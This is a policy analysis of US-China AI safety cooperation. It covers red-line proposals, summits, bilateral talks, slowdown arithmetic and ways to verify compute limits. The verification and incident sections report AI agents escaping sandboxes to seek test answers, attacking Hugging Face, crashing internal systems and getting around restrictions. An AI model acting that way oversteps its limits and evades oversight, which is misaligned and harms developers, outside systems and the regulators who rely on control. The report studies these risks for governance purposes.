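Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, have gone further than most companies in either country in calling for limits on AI. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They also proposed red lines against systems that seek power, deceive their developers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction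 or carry out serious cyber attacks. Participants at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 called for verifiable red lines.

The Beijing rule on self-improvement addresses the same danger as Amodei's proposed speed limit, and Chinese scientists supported it more than two years before he published his proposal. It also shows that such a rule does not have to come with export controls or a promise to keep one country ahead.

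Chinese scientists can also raise these dangers in the state press. In November, Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* quoted Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of Fangcun AI, the Beijing group that tested DeepSeek's model. Dong said some models had "already demonstrated autonomous attack capabilities" and that waiting for damage before fixing weaknesses could lead to significant losses. He Jifeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted developers to build safety in from the start, partly through formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified.

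Two months earlier, the same newspaper had accused Amodei of hypocrisy for raising similar dangers. But neither Dong nor He called in the article for slower development or for limits on another country's industry. Chinese scientists can apparently express considerable alarm in the state press as long as they propose better engineering as the remedy.

### Why the concern stops short of company statements

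This may be partly because journalists have mostly asked the companies about something else. CNBC asked about a slowdown, which many Chinese scientists who worry about AI risk do not support either, so an executive who fully agreed with Dong could still have declined to comment.

American companies also hear safety concerns from their own employees and recruits, a channel that seems much weaker in China. Researchers who worried about AI founded Anthropic, and people with similar worries went to work there. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. He is praising his own strategy, so the effect may be smaller than he claims, but American employees did sign the July letter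 before their employers took up its cause. China's best-known safety advocates mostly work at universities and state institutes. They can write to a company or speak at the same conference, but they do not decide what it releases, and it does not lose staff when it ignores them.

The source of the warnings also makes them harder for Chinese companies to endorse. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of taking its models' abilities without permission and wants Washington to cut off their access to chips. A Chinese company that endorsed Amodei's warning would be supporting a competitor whose plan includes holding it back. This would make an executive cautious even if he thought the warning was true.

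Distrust of Amodei explains the companies' refusal to discuss a slowdown much better than it explains the gaps in their technical reports. They were publishing few safety results long before his essay, and they could release their test scores without mentioning him.

Chinese AI companies have come to share some of the scientists' concern, as Zhipu's participation in the open-weight risk framework shows. When StepFun's Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai statement, the people calling for verifiable red lines were still mainly scientists. A founder who signed the same text after September 2026 might appear to be siding with Amodei.

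## What the reticence means for international commitments

A Chinese laboratory's own management, an industry body such as the AIIA, or the Chinese state could commit the laboratory to slowing down or holding back a model. A company can act quickly, but it can drop its promise, and its Chinese rivals need not follow. The AIIA can gather many signatures at once, but its text does not oblige a signatory to stop. The state can bind all nine developers through the CAC's control over public launches, though it has not yet used that power to require dangerous-capability tests.

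Internationally, the state has done most of the signing.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted a global summit on AI since 2023.

| Summit | Chinese government | US government | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed the declaration | Signed | Alibaba and Tencent attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Attended, but did not sign the ministerial statement | Signed | Zhipu signed the company commitments |
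| Paris, February 2025 | Signed the declaration | Refused | MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments days earlier |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed the declaration | Signed | No new signatories to the Seoul commitments |

At Bletchley, China agreed with the United States and others that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release, but neither China nor any Chinese company joined them.

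The declarations are not binding, and their focus has changed. By the Paris and New Delhi summits, the hosts were more interested in access to AI and its economic benefits than in loss of control, so China's later signatures are weaker evidence of its view of frontier risk than its first. The United States has been no more consistent, having refused to sign in Paris. The Seoul commitments remain the only product of these summits that includes specific actions for a Chinese company to take.

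### The UN dialogue and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United Nations brought all 193 member states together in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Before the meeting, it collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Some experts who later discussed the meeting found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

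Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry said in September that the country wanted the UN to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. CAICT, a state institute, also used a summit in Geneva to invite organisations around the world to pool their resources for evaluating models. The companies whose models CAICT tests did not make that offer themselves.

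The UN is a poor place to negotiate a slowdown, however, because any agreement would depend on the United States and China. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most of the other 191 members have no frontier project to slow down.

On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. It will be based in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues list Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among its reported founders and note that no major Western democracy joined. They describe its purpose as building infrastructure and capacity in developing countries. Xi announced 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from such countries.

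Observers disagree about whether China intends WAICO to rival the UN or supplement it. Graylin thinks China intends a rival, but that the organisation's actual work supplements the UN. The answer hardly matters for pacing AI development, because China is the only reported member with leading frontier developers. A limit agreed within WAICO would restrain Chinese companies but not their American competitors, so Beijing has little reason to propose one there.

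### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been trying to discuss AI risk since November 2023, when Xi met President Biden near San Francisco. Four people who attended the first formal session, in Geneva in May 2024, said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

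The two presidents nevertheless agreed in Peru that November that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), no second round of AI talks took place after Trump returned to office, and the dialogue stalled until he visited Beijing in May 2026.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped restart talks between the American and Chinese governments. Anthropic had publicly described the model as dangerous, and the Los Angeles Times reports that alarm in both capitals over its hacking abilities prompted quiet discussions before the visit. No Chinese developer has given the two governments a comparable reason to talk, although GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's agents might have been a smaller one.

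The trade officials leading the new dialogue, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, held its first session during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump and Xi then endorsed the dialogue in Washington. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced it as a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

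The two announcements are nearly the same apart from the name. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither announcement mentions slowing down. Ten days earlier, Forlini (2026) had reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts did not expect an agreement to slow down.

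Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed neither. A week later, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

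Placing the dialogue in the trade channel gives it senior sponsors who meet often, but it ties AI risk to the quarrel over chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's Treasury, which leads the American side of the talks on AI risk, therefore helped write the newest restriction on China's AI industry. This would not have reassured Chinese officials who already suspected a trap.

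At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said China and the United States should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Mint, citing Fox News, reports that he also said both leaders wanted regulations. Trump's two remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should write its own regulations.

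The next day, Bessent announced one concrete result, an agreement between the presidents that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the understanding on nuclear weapons, but it applies to armed forces and does not limit how companies train or release models.

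In early December, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. They may have met without announcing it, since the Commerce Ministry disclosed the September session only after it had happened. Speakers at the Hong Kong forum still saw the two arrangements as the best opening for cooperation on safety. Gao Wen wanted cooperation in order to speed up AI progress, which is not Amodei's aim.

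Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more pessimistic. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He believes China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up. He still sees the talks as useful for building confidence.

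### American pledges with no Chinese signatories

The most demanding recent promises all come from American companies. They include Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access, which Altman said OpenAI would match. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

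No Chinese company has joined Amodei's proposed common standards or the accord, but this is weak evidence of reticence because neither was open to Chinese companies in practice. Amodei addressed his proposal to companies in democratic countries, and the accord was between the American president and American companies. Western executives also get invitations that Chinese executives do not. France brought the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to the G7 leaders' summit in June, and Tanner and colleagues name none of the nine Chinese developers among the guests.

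A Chinese company could still make the same evaluator pledge without an invitation. The evaluators would not have to be American, since Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI could evaluate its models. None of the nine is known to have offered anything similar.

In any bargain, Washington also could not at present promise Beijing that American companies would slow down, because it has given itself no general power to make them. In his executive order of June 2026, Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but compliance is voluntary and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. CAISI has separate testing agreements with five American developers, and Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear how these will connect with the order.

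### How long a lead lasts

A simple calculation helps show how much it matters if the Chinese companies stay out. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, measured in months of progress at the industry's normal pace. If the leader slows to pace r while the follower moves at pace f, where 1 is the normal pace, the gap shrinks by f − r months of progress each month and closes after L/(f − r) months.

The table uses assumed paces for illustration and is not a forecast. The last column shows the leader's delay in reaching its final level of capability, compared with full pace. This delay is (1 − r) times the length of the slowdown.

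| Lead at the start (L) | Leader's pace (r) | Follower's pace (f) | Lead gone after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.5 | 1 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 0.75 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 0.67 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | No limit |
| 8 months | 0.5 | 1 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 1 | 24 months | 12 months |

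In the first row, American companies work at half speed and Chinese companies carry on as before. After eight months, the Americans have made four months of progress and the Chinese eight, which erases the Americans' four-month lead. In the second row, the Chinese companies slow to three-quarters of their normal pace without any agreement, because they learn from American models and have fewer new ones to learn from. The lead then lasts sixteen months.

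If the follower does not slow down, the delay gained always equals the leader's original lead. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but adds no further delay. At three-quarters speed, a four-month American lead would last sixteen months, but the frontier would still be postponed by only four months. This is why Amodei says that pacing within democracies cannot exceed their lead.

It also explains why he wants the lead to grow. A lead of four to eight months can't provide the extra year or two he hopes for while Chinese companies continue at full speed, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants to secure could. However, a Chinese slowdown of one third (third row) would help the Americans as much as tripling their lead from four months to twelve (last row).

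Real paces would not stay constant. A follower that depends on copying has less to copy as it gets closer, so the gap might stop shrinking before it reached zero. Recursive self-improvement could have the opposite effect, since a follower that let its models speed up its research while the leader held back might have a pace above 1. Also, f is the pace of the fastest Chinese company, so if Zhipu and Moonshot slowed down and DeepSeek did not, f would be DeepSeek's pace.

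### How large a lead would be enough

Qian found no clear answer in Washington to how large a lead would be enough for the slowdown to begin, and doubts that any lead would feel large enough. People keep pointing to Chinese advantages, such as returning researchers, that would matter little during a slowdown. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

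If this is right, the actual lead, L, can rise from four months to eight or twelve without anybody slowing down, because the lead people want rises too. People could then always use "get ahead first" as an argument against regulating the pace of AI. Anthropic has at least named a figure, but as a goal for export controls, not as a lead at which it would be ready to slow down.

Opponents of a slowdown reply that if China does not reciprocate, the United States will eventually lose its lead at the frontier. In November, Bessent made the related argument that the American companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The arithmetic supports the opponents' reply up to a point, because whenever f is greater than r, even a large lead eventually runs out.

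But this is an argument against an open-ended slowdown. American companies could decide in advance to return to full speed when their lead had fallen to two months. If they started with a four-month lead and worked at half speed while the follower worked at full speed, their lead would shrink to two months after four months, and they would have gained two months of delay. That is about as long as the shortest wait under Amodei's proposed speed limit, and the United States would keep at least half its lead.

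A rule like this requires someone to measure the American lead fairly accurately, and current estimates range from about four to eight months. These estimates are based on released models, so they would miss a stronger one that a Chinese company was using internally. American planners would have to allow for this possibility, and the less Chinese developers disclose, the larger that allowance has to be. The companies' silence therefore shortens the slowdown that Americans would consider safe, even if the companies have nothing to hide.

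Qian is right that a policy of waiting for a comfortable lead needs a number, and the opponents are right that China's pace matters. But whether slowing down is wise also depends on how likely an uncontrolled AI is and how much safety work developers could do with the extra months, and the formula includes neither factor.

### Company pledges and state agreement

A pledge by companies would be a quicker way to bring China into international commitments than an agreement between governments. It needs no summit, and the companies signing it would understand the technology. Chinese companies have shown they will state limits in public, whether by signing the Seoul commitments or, like Moonshot, by announcing their own aims on hacking.

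A pledge to slow down would be much harder to make than either of these. A single company that kept it would lose customers to eight domestic rivals while barely changing China's overall pace, so most of the leading companies would have to act together. They would probably also need the government's approval, since Beijing has rejected the American proposal.

Silence harms international commitments more than the other routes because a pledge is itself a public statement. A foreign company seeking a Chinese partner would not know which of the nine developers to approach, what limits it might accept, or what it already does. DeepSeek may already follow stricter internal rules than some signatories of the Seoul commitments, but if it does not publish them, no American company can cite them to justify its own restraint. The American companies have to plan as though f were 1. In the illustration,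 that assumption limits a slowdown to eight months, when it could otherwise last sixteen or twenty-four.

An agreement between the states avoids the collective action problem. China could apply one rule to all nine companies, including those that have said nothing about frontier risk, and no company would fall behind a domestic rival by complying. But to enforce a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, the CAC would need authority over what companies do with models before launch, which current rules do not cover.

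The two governments could still sign an agreement despite the companies' silence, but they might have little to act on. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. China already requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but that requirement might not cover an AI agent that damages only its developer's own training system. If the developer didn't report the damage, the Chinese government would have nothing to share with the other government. A company that says nothing publicly could still report fully to the regulator, but outsiders cannot see whether Chinese companies do so.

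The developers' silence also means Beijing faces one less source of political pressure. No Chinese developer is known to have asked Beijing to help control the industry's pace, as American employees and executives have asked Washington. Scientists such as Xue Lan can describe the danger to officials, but they cannot offer to slow a laboratory's work.

Distrust of Washington is probably a greater obstacle than any of this. People whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. They also showed unprompted interest in an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin expects proposals about criminals and terrorists misusing AI to do better in Beijing than proposals about loss of control. Countries can more easily agree to act against a shared enemy than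 to accept shared limits, though Xi's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that loss of control is still open for discussion.

An agreement on misuse would still greatly affect the Chinese companies. Bessent said in May that he wanted a protocol to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Fudan University. If the two governments took that aim seriously, they would have to decide which open-weight models are too dangerous to publish, and Chinese developers could lose foreign users as a result. The companies have publicly left the subject to trade negotiators, though they may be making their case to officials in private.

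## How commitments could be verified

AI companies, especially Chinese ones, publish too little for either government to check an agreement by reading what they disclose. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) looked at thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones publish detailed information on novel risks from their products. Any agreement would therefore need verification, meaning ways for one party to check independently that another keeps its promises.

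*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) splits verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check what a company declares, for example that the model it submitted for testing is the one it trained, and find out whether the company left anything out. Both tasks are harder when a company says little, because there are fewer claims to check and more places where something could be missing.

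| Method | What outsiders observe | Chinese cooperation needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing published weights | How a released model behaves | None | In use |
| Shared tests of unreleased models | How a model behaves before release | Access to the model and a tester both sides trust | In use in the US and Britain; only a proposal between the US and China |
| Monitoring chips, data centres and power | Where large computing sites are and, with devices inside, what they run | None for satellites; a great deal inside the building | Satellites in use; much of the equipment unbuilt |
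| Incident reporting | Accidents and near misses | Honest reports from companies and officials | Chinese domestic rules exist; no shared definitions |
| Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | Records, and what staff know | Legal access and protection for staff | Precedents in other fields; a proposal for AI |

### Testing models after release

Outsiders can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, and Chinese companies also test each other's models. Colville describes a September paper in which Alibaba's AI group compared its own Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to look for answers, though Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba had an interest in making a competitor look worse, but anyone who doubts the result can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test.

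Testing published models suits promises about what a company will release. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking, and testers can compare any model it publishes with the best ones already available. But they would discover a breach only after copies of the weights had spread too widely to recall.

The method also misses models that a company keeps for its own use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that secret internal systems are harder to monitor than publicly available models. This is a serious gap for Amodei's proposed speed limit, which concerns what a developer does with a new model inside the company. If Beijing restricted foreign access to China's strongest models, they might be misused less, but foreigners would lose their easiest way of checking them.

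### Shared tests before release

CAISI already tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements, but its annual budget is only $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for UK AISI, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. No Chinese institution is known to combine the legal access, technical skill and independence that a foreign government would want in a partner.

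CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main function was to represent China abroad and that it did not test models itself. Its leaders credibly claimed to have the government's support, but the exact relationship was unclear. Several of its members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, do run tests, though Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good those tests were.

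Shanghai AI Laboratory is the stronger candidate on technical grounds. Its OpenCompass platform covers hundreds of benchmarks, according to Graylin and colleagues. The laboratory also trains large models, so its engineers know how to examine a model's internal activity and the copies that developers save partway through training.

The same experience gives the laboratory a conflict of interest. It builds models that compete with the ones it would judge, depends on government support and has commercial operations. It could judge a rival too harshly or a national champion too leniently, and foreigners would struggle to detect either. It also has no known legal power to demand an unreleased model.

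Chinese regulators have more power but less expertise. Technology analyst Poe Zhao, interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, notes that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service. Framework 3.0 calls for developers to validate safety during training, but it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to stay in the laboratory while developers do this. Delo reports that some Chinese agencies lack the technical ability to assess the most advanced models, and that many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a model or its logs.

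The government could put the laboratory's engineers on a team led by the CAC. Delo reports that officials from the CAC and the economic planning agency have already visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, so the state can evidently gain access when it wants to. Such a team would solve the access problem, but Washington would not consider the testers independent.

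Neither country is likely to hand its unreleased models to the other. Under mutual recognition, each would run agreed tests on its own companies' models and accept the other's results. Graylin includes a jointly recognised set of tests among the steps he thinks would not require trust. This seems too optimistic, because each side would still have to trust the other to test the real model and report the result honestly.

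The two sides could start by separately testing the same open-weight model and comparing their scores. Similar scores would show that both sets of testers were competent, but not that either would report honestly on a secret model. The two sides would also need to share test questions about hacking and biology. Those questions are sensitive, and a developer that obtained them could train its model to answer them correctly.

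### Finding large training runs

A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, which need a building, electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a site would have to be for outsiders to miss it. The paper measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside |
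|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building; satellites usually find it |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket; hard to distinguish |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container; nothing distinctive |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which software found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimates assume nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

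Electricity records could help inspectors find data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and Chinese utilities would have to share the records. Inspectors could also check sales records. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the others are traceable too, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

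New chips are easier to count because a few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory they need. But Huawei's chips come from Chinese factories, so a complete count would require inspectors there as well. As China makes more of its own chips, foreigners will learn less about its computing power from their sales records.

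Even a perfect list of data centres would not show what each one was being used for, because chips training a model and chips answering customers' questions can sit in identical buildings. Baker and colleagues describe devices that could distinguish these uses, including taps on the cables between chips, power sensors, and features inside the chips that record their activity. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training run to see whether they got the same result. All of these technical checks require access to the site, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

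Chinese training on rented chips abroad may be easier to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses three checks that it considers feasible within about a year: where a chip is, who is using it, and what for. A chip in a Southeast Asian data centre would pass the location check even if a Chinese company were renting it. The other two checks could reveal the company, and the data centre and the host country could carry them out without Beijing's help.

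A customer could avoid scrutiny by using a shell company or by moving its training to Huawei chips in China. The American restriction on remote access in November may slow Chinese developers, but it could also push training to China, where it would be harder for the US government to monitor.

### Agreeing on what counts as an incident

Incident reports can reveal a danger that tests missed. At the December forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke said that China and the United States should align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which incidents companies must report, according to The Free Press Journal. In April 2026, Gomez, Ball and colleagues noted in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that reporting requirements were appearing in national policies, but no working criteria existed for deciding when one country should alert others.

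China already has much of the domestic reporting system needed to verify commitments. Rules the CAC issued in September 2025 require most network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial regulator within four hours, and the provincial regulator to tell the CAC within another hour. The rules cover events that damage networks, systems or data and harm the Chinese state, society or economy, according to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) adds that providers of generative AI must report illegal content and misuse. No American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, so in this respect China is better placed than the United States to supply information.

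How much of this information was useful would depend on the definition chosen. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the United States has proposed notifications for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The table applies three possible definitions to events from 2026, treating each event as if it had happened in China. The answers are judgments, since nobody has tested the definitions yet.

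| Event | Damage with wider effects | Threat to national security | Agent gets around a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| DeepSeek's agents bring down internal systems | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3 leaves a testing environment | No | No | Yes |

If developers had to report only incidents that caused harm, officials would miss most early warnings. But requiring a report every time an agent got around a restriction could produce more reports than officials could review, since DeepSeek alone serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. An intermediate rule might require a report when an agent reaches a system outside its developer's control or disables the means of shutting it down, even if it does no damage.

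Chinese officials may be open to this. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, warned on 1 September about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack outside systems, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The two governments could borrow shared vocabulary from the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which has 29 criteria. But China is not an OECD member and may prefer terms it helped to write.

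Even with good definitions, one government might not answer the other's calls. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a collision between military aircraft in 2001. The two countries' defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, so a call requested at the start of the attack on Hugging Face could not have taken place until most of the attack was over.

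Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want regular meetings to agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They would include industry representatives, which would give Chinese developers a place to discuss accidents without speaking to the press.

Incident reporting remains a weak check on whether a company is keeping a promise. If no report arrives, there may have been no incident, the company may have hidden one, or its government may have decided not to pass the report on.

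### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

People inside a company know things that no satellite can show. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 ways to check whether laboratories are doing forbidden research. Many would also work for a rule about training or testing, and several have precedents:

- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
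- The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a facility's staff.
- The convention also lets a member state request an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the other state cannot refuse.
- The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants would resemble resident nuclear inspectors. China has not proposed anything similar.

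*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, treats short-notice inspections as critical. The precedent from the Chemical Weapons Convention is not entirely encouraging, because no country has ever used its right to request such an inspection. The right may deter cheating, but governments may also find it too confrontational to use.

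Baker and colleagues point out that the value of interviews and whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large company would find it difficult to keep a violation secret. DeepSeek's paper on sandboxes has more than 130 authors, and a major training run would probably involve many engineers, managers and suppliers.

Whistleblowers would need a safe way to speak. Many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy, and an engineer who told a foreign body about a secret project might face prosecution. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, but DeepSeek employees reportedly face travel limits that could prevent them from claiming it. The draft treaty also acknowledges that governments may see rewards for whistleblowers as paying their citizens to betray their own country. Beijing would more easily accept a joint body with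 Chinese staff, but an engineer might trust it less.

### A worked example

Suppose the two governments agree that companies must declare any training run that will use more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a Chinese company then secretly trains a model using twice that amount. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require licences for training runs starting at 10²⁵ calculations.

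The length of a run of 2 × 10²⁵ calculations depends on the number of chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated maximum, the length in days is 2 × 10²⁵ divided by the product of that speed, the number of chips and the 86,400 seconds in a day.

| Chips | Time needed | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 days | Very probably |
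| 10,000 | 58 days | Usually |
| 1,000 | 19 months | Probably not |
| 100 | 16 years | No |

A company could hide the run in a site with 1,000 chips, but the model would be out of date by the time training finished. A stricter limit would be easier to evade. If companies had to declare runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a run of twice that size would take the same site only 58 days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such small runs to become more important, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous model.

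The company would probably do better to use a known data centre and say that the chips were serving customers. Satellite images would show the same building as before. Network taps or on-chip records would be most likely to expose the run, if Beijing had allowed inspectors to install them and they worked as intended. If the company had rented the chips abroad, the provider's records would show 10,000 chips in use for two months, and a check on the work would show what the chips were doing.

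Outside testers could examine a model only after its release, and even then the weights would not show whether training had stayed under the compute limit. A common rule of thumb puts training at six calculations per active parameter for each token. By that rule, Epoch AI's estimate for Qwen3-235B corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens of training. The same model would have crossed the limit at about 76 trillion tokens, but its weights would take up the same amount of space. An unexpectedly capable model would arouse suspicion, but better data or distillation could also explain the improvement.

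Testers who saw the model before release would face the same uncertainty unless they could inspect the training records, and the company could withhold the model from them. An incident report would expose the run only if something went wrong during it. The company's engineers would know what had happened, and an inspector with access to the logs could probably confirm it. An inspector who visited every three months might arrive after the run had ended.

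The company might also exploit the wording by stopping just below the limit, then training the same model further and calling the extra work an update. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all the computing power used on a model, including later training.

Inspectors would also have less time each year. If the company's computing power doubled every six months, the 58-day run would take 29 days after six months and 15 days after a year. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies this problem for a stricter agreement, in which both countries pause development. In his example, a follower six months behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader. After a two-year pause, with both sides still adding chips, it would need less than six months. Both countries would have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring cost half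 as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start. These figures come from assumed values, but they show why a monitoring system that is adequate today might not stay adequate.

### Incidents at Sea and the IAEA

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, participants in a session on cooperation raised the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other, how to signal their intentions and how to discuss accidents. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet. Graylin finds the comparison useful because the two countries expected to remain adversaries. For AI, he suggests a shared classification of incidents, a standard reporting form, and thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent.

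An AI version of the naval agreement could help the two governments manage an incident they both knew about, but it would do little to reveal a hidden one. Both crews see a near-collision between warships, but if an AI agent escapes inside a Chinese laboratory, the Americans may not know until it reaches a foreign system.

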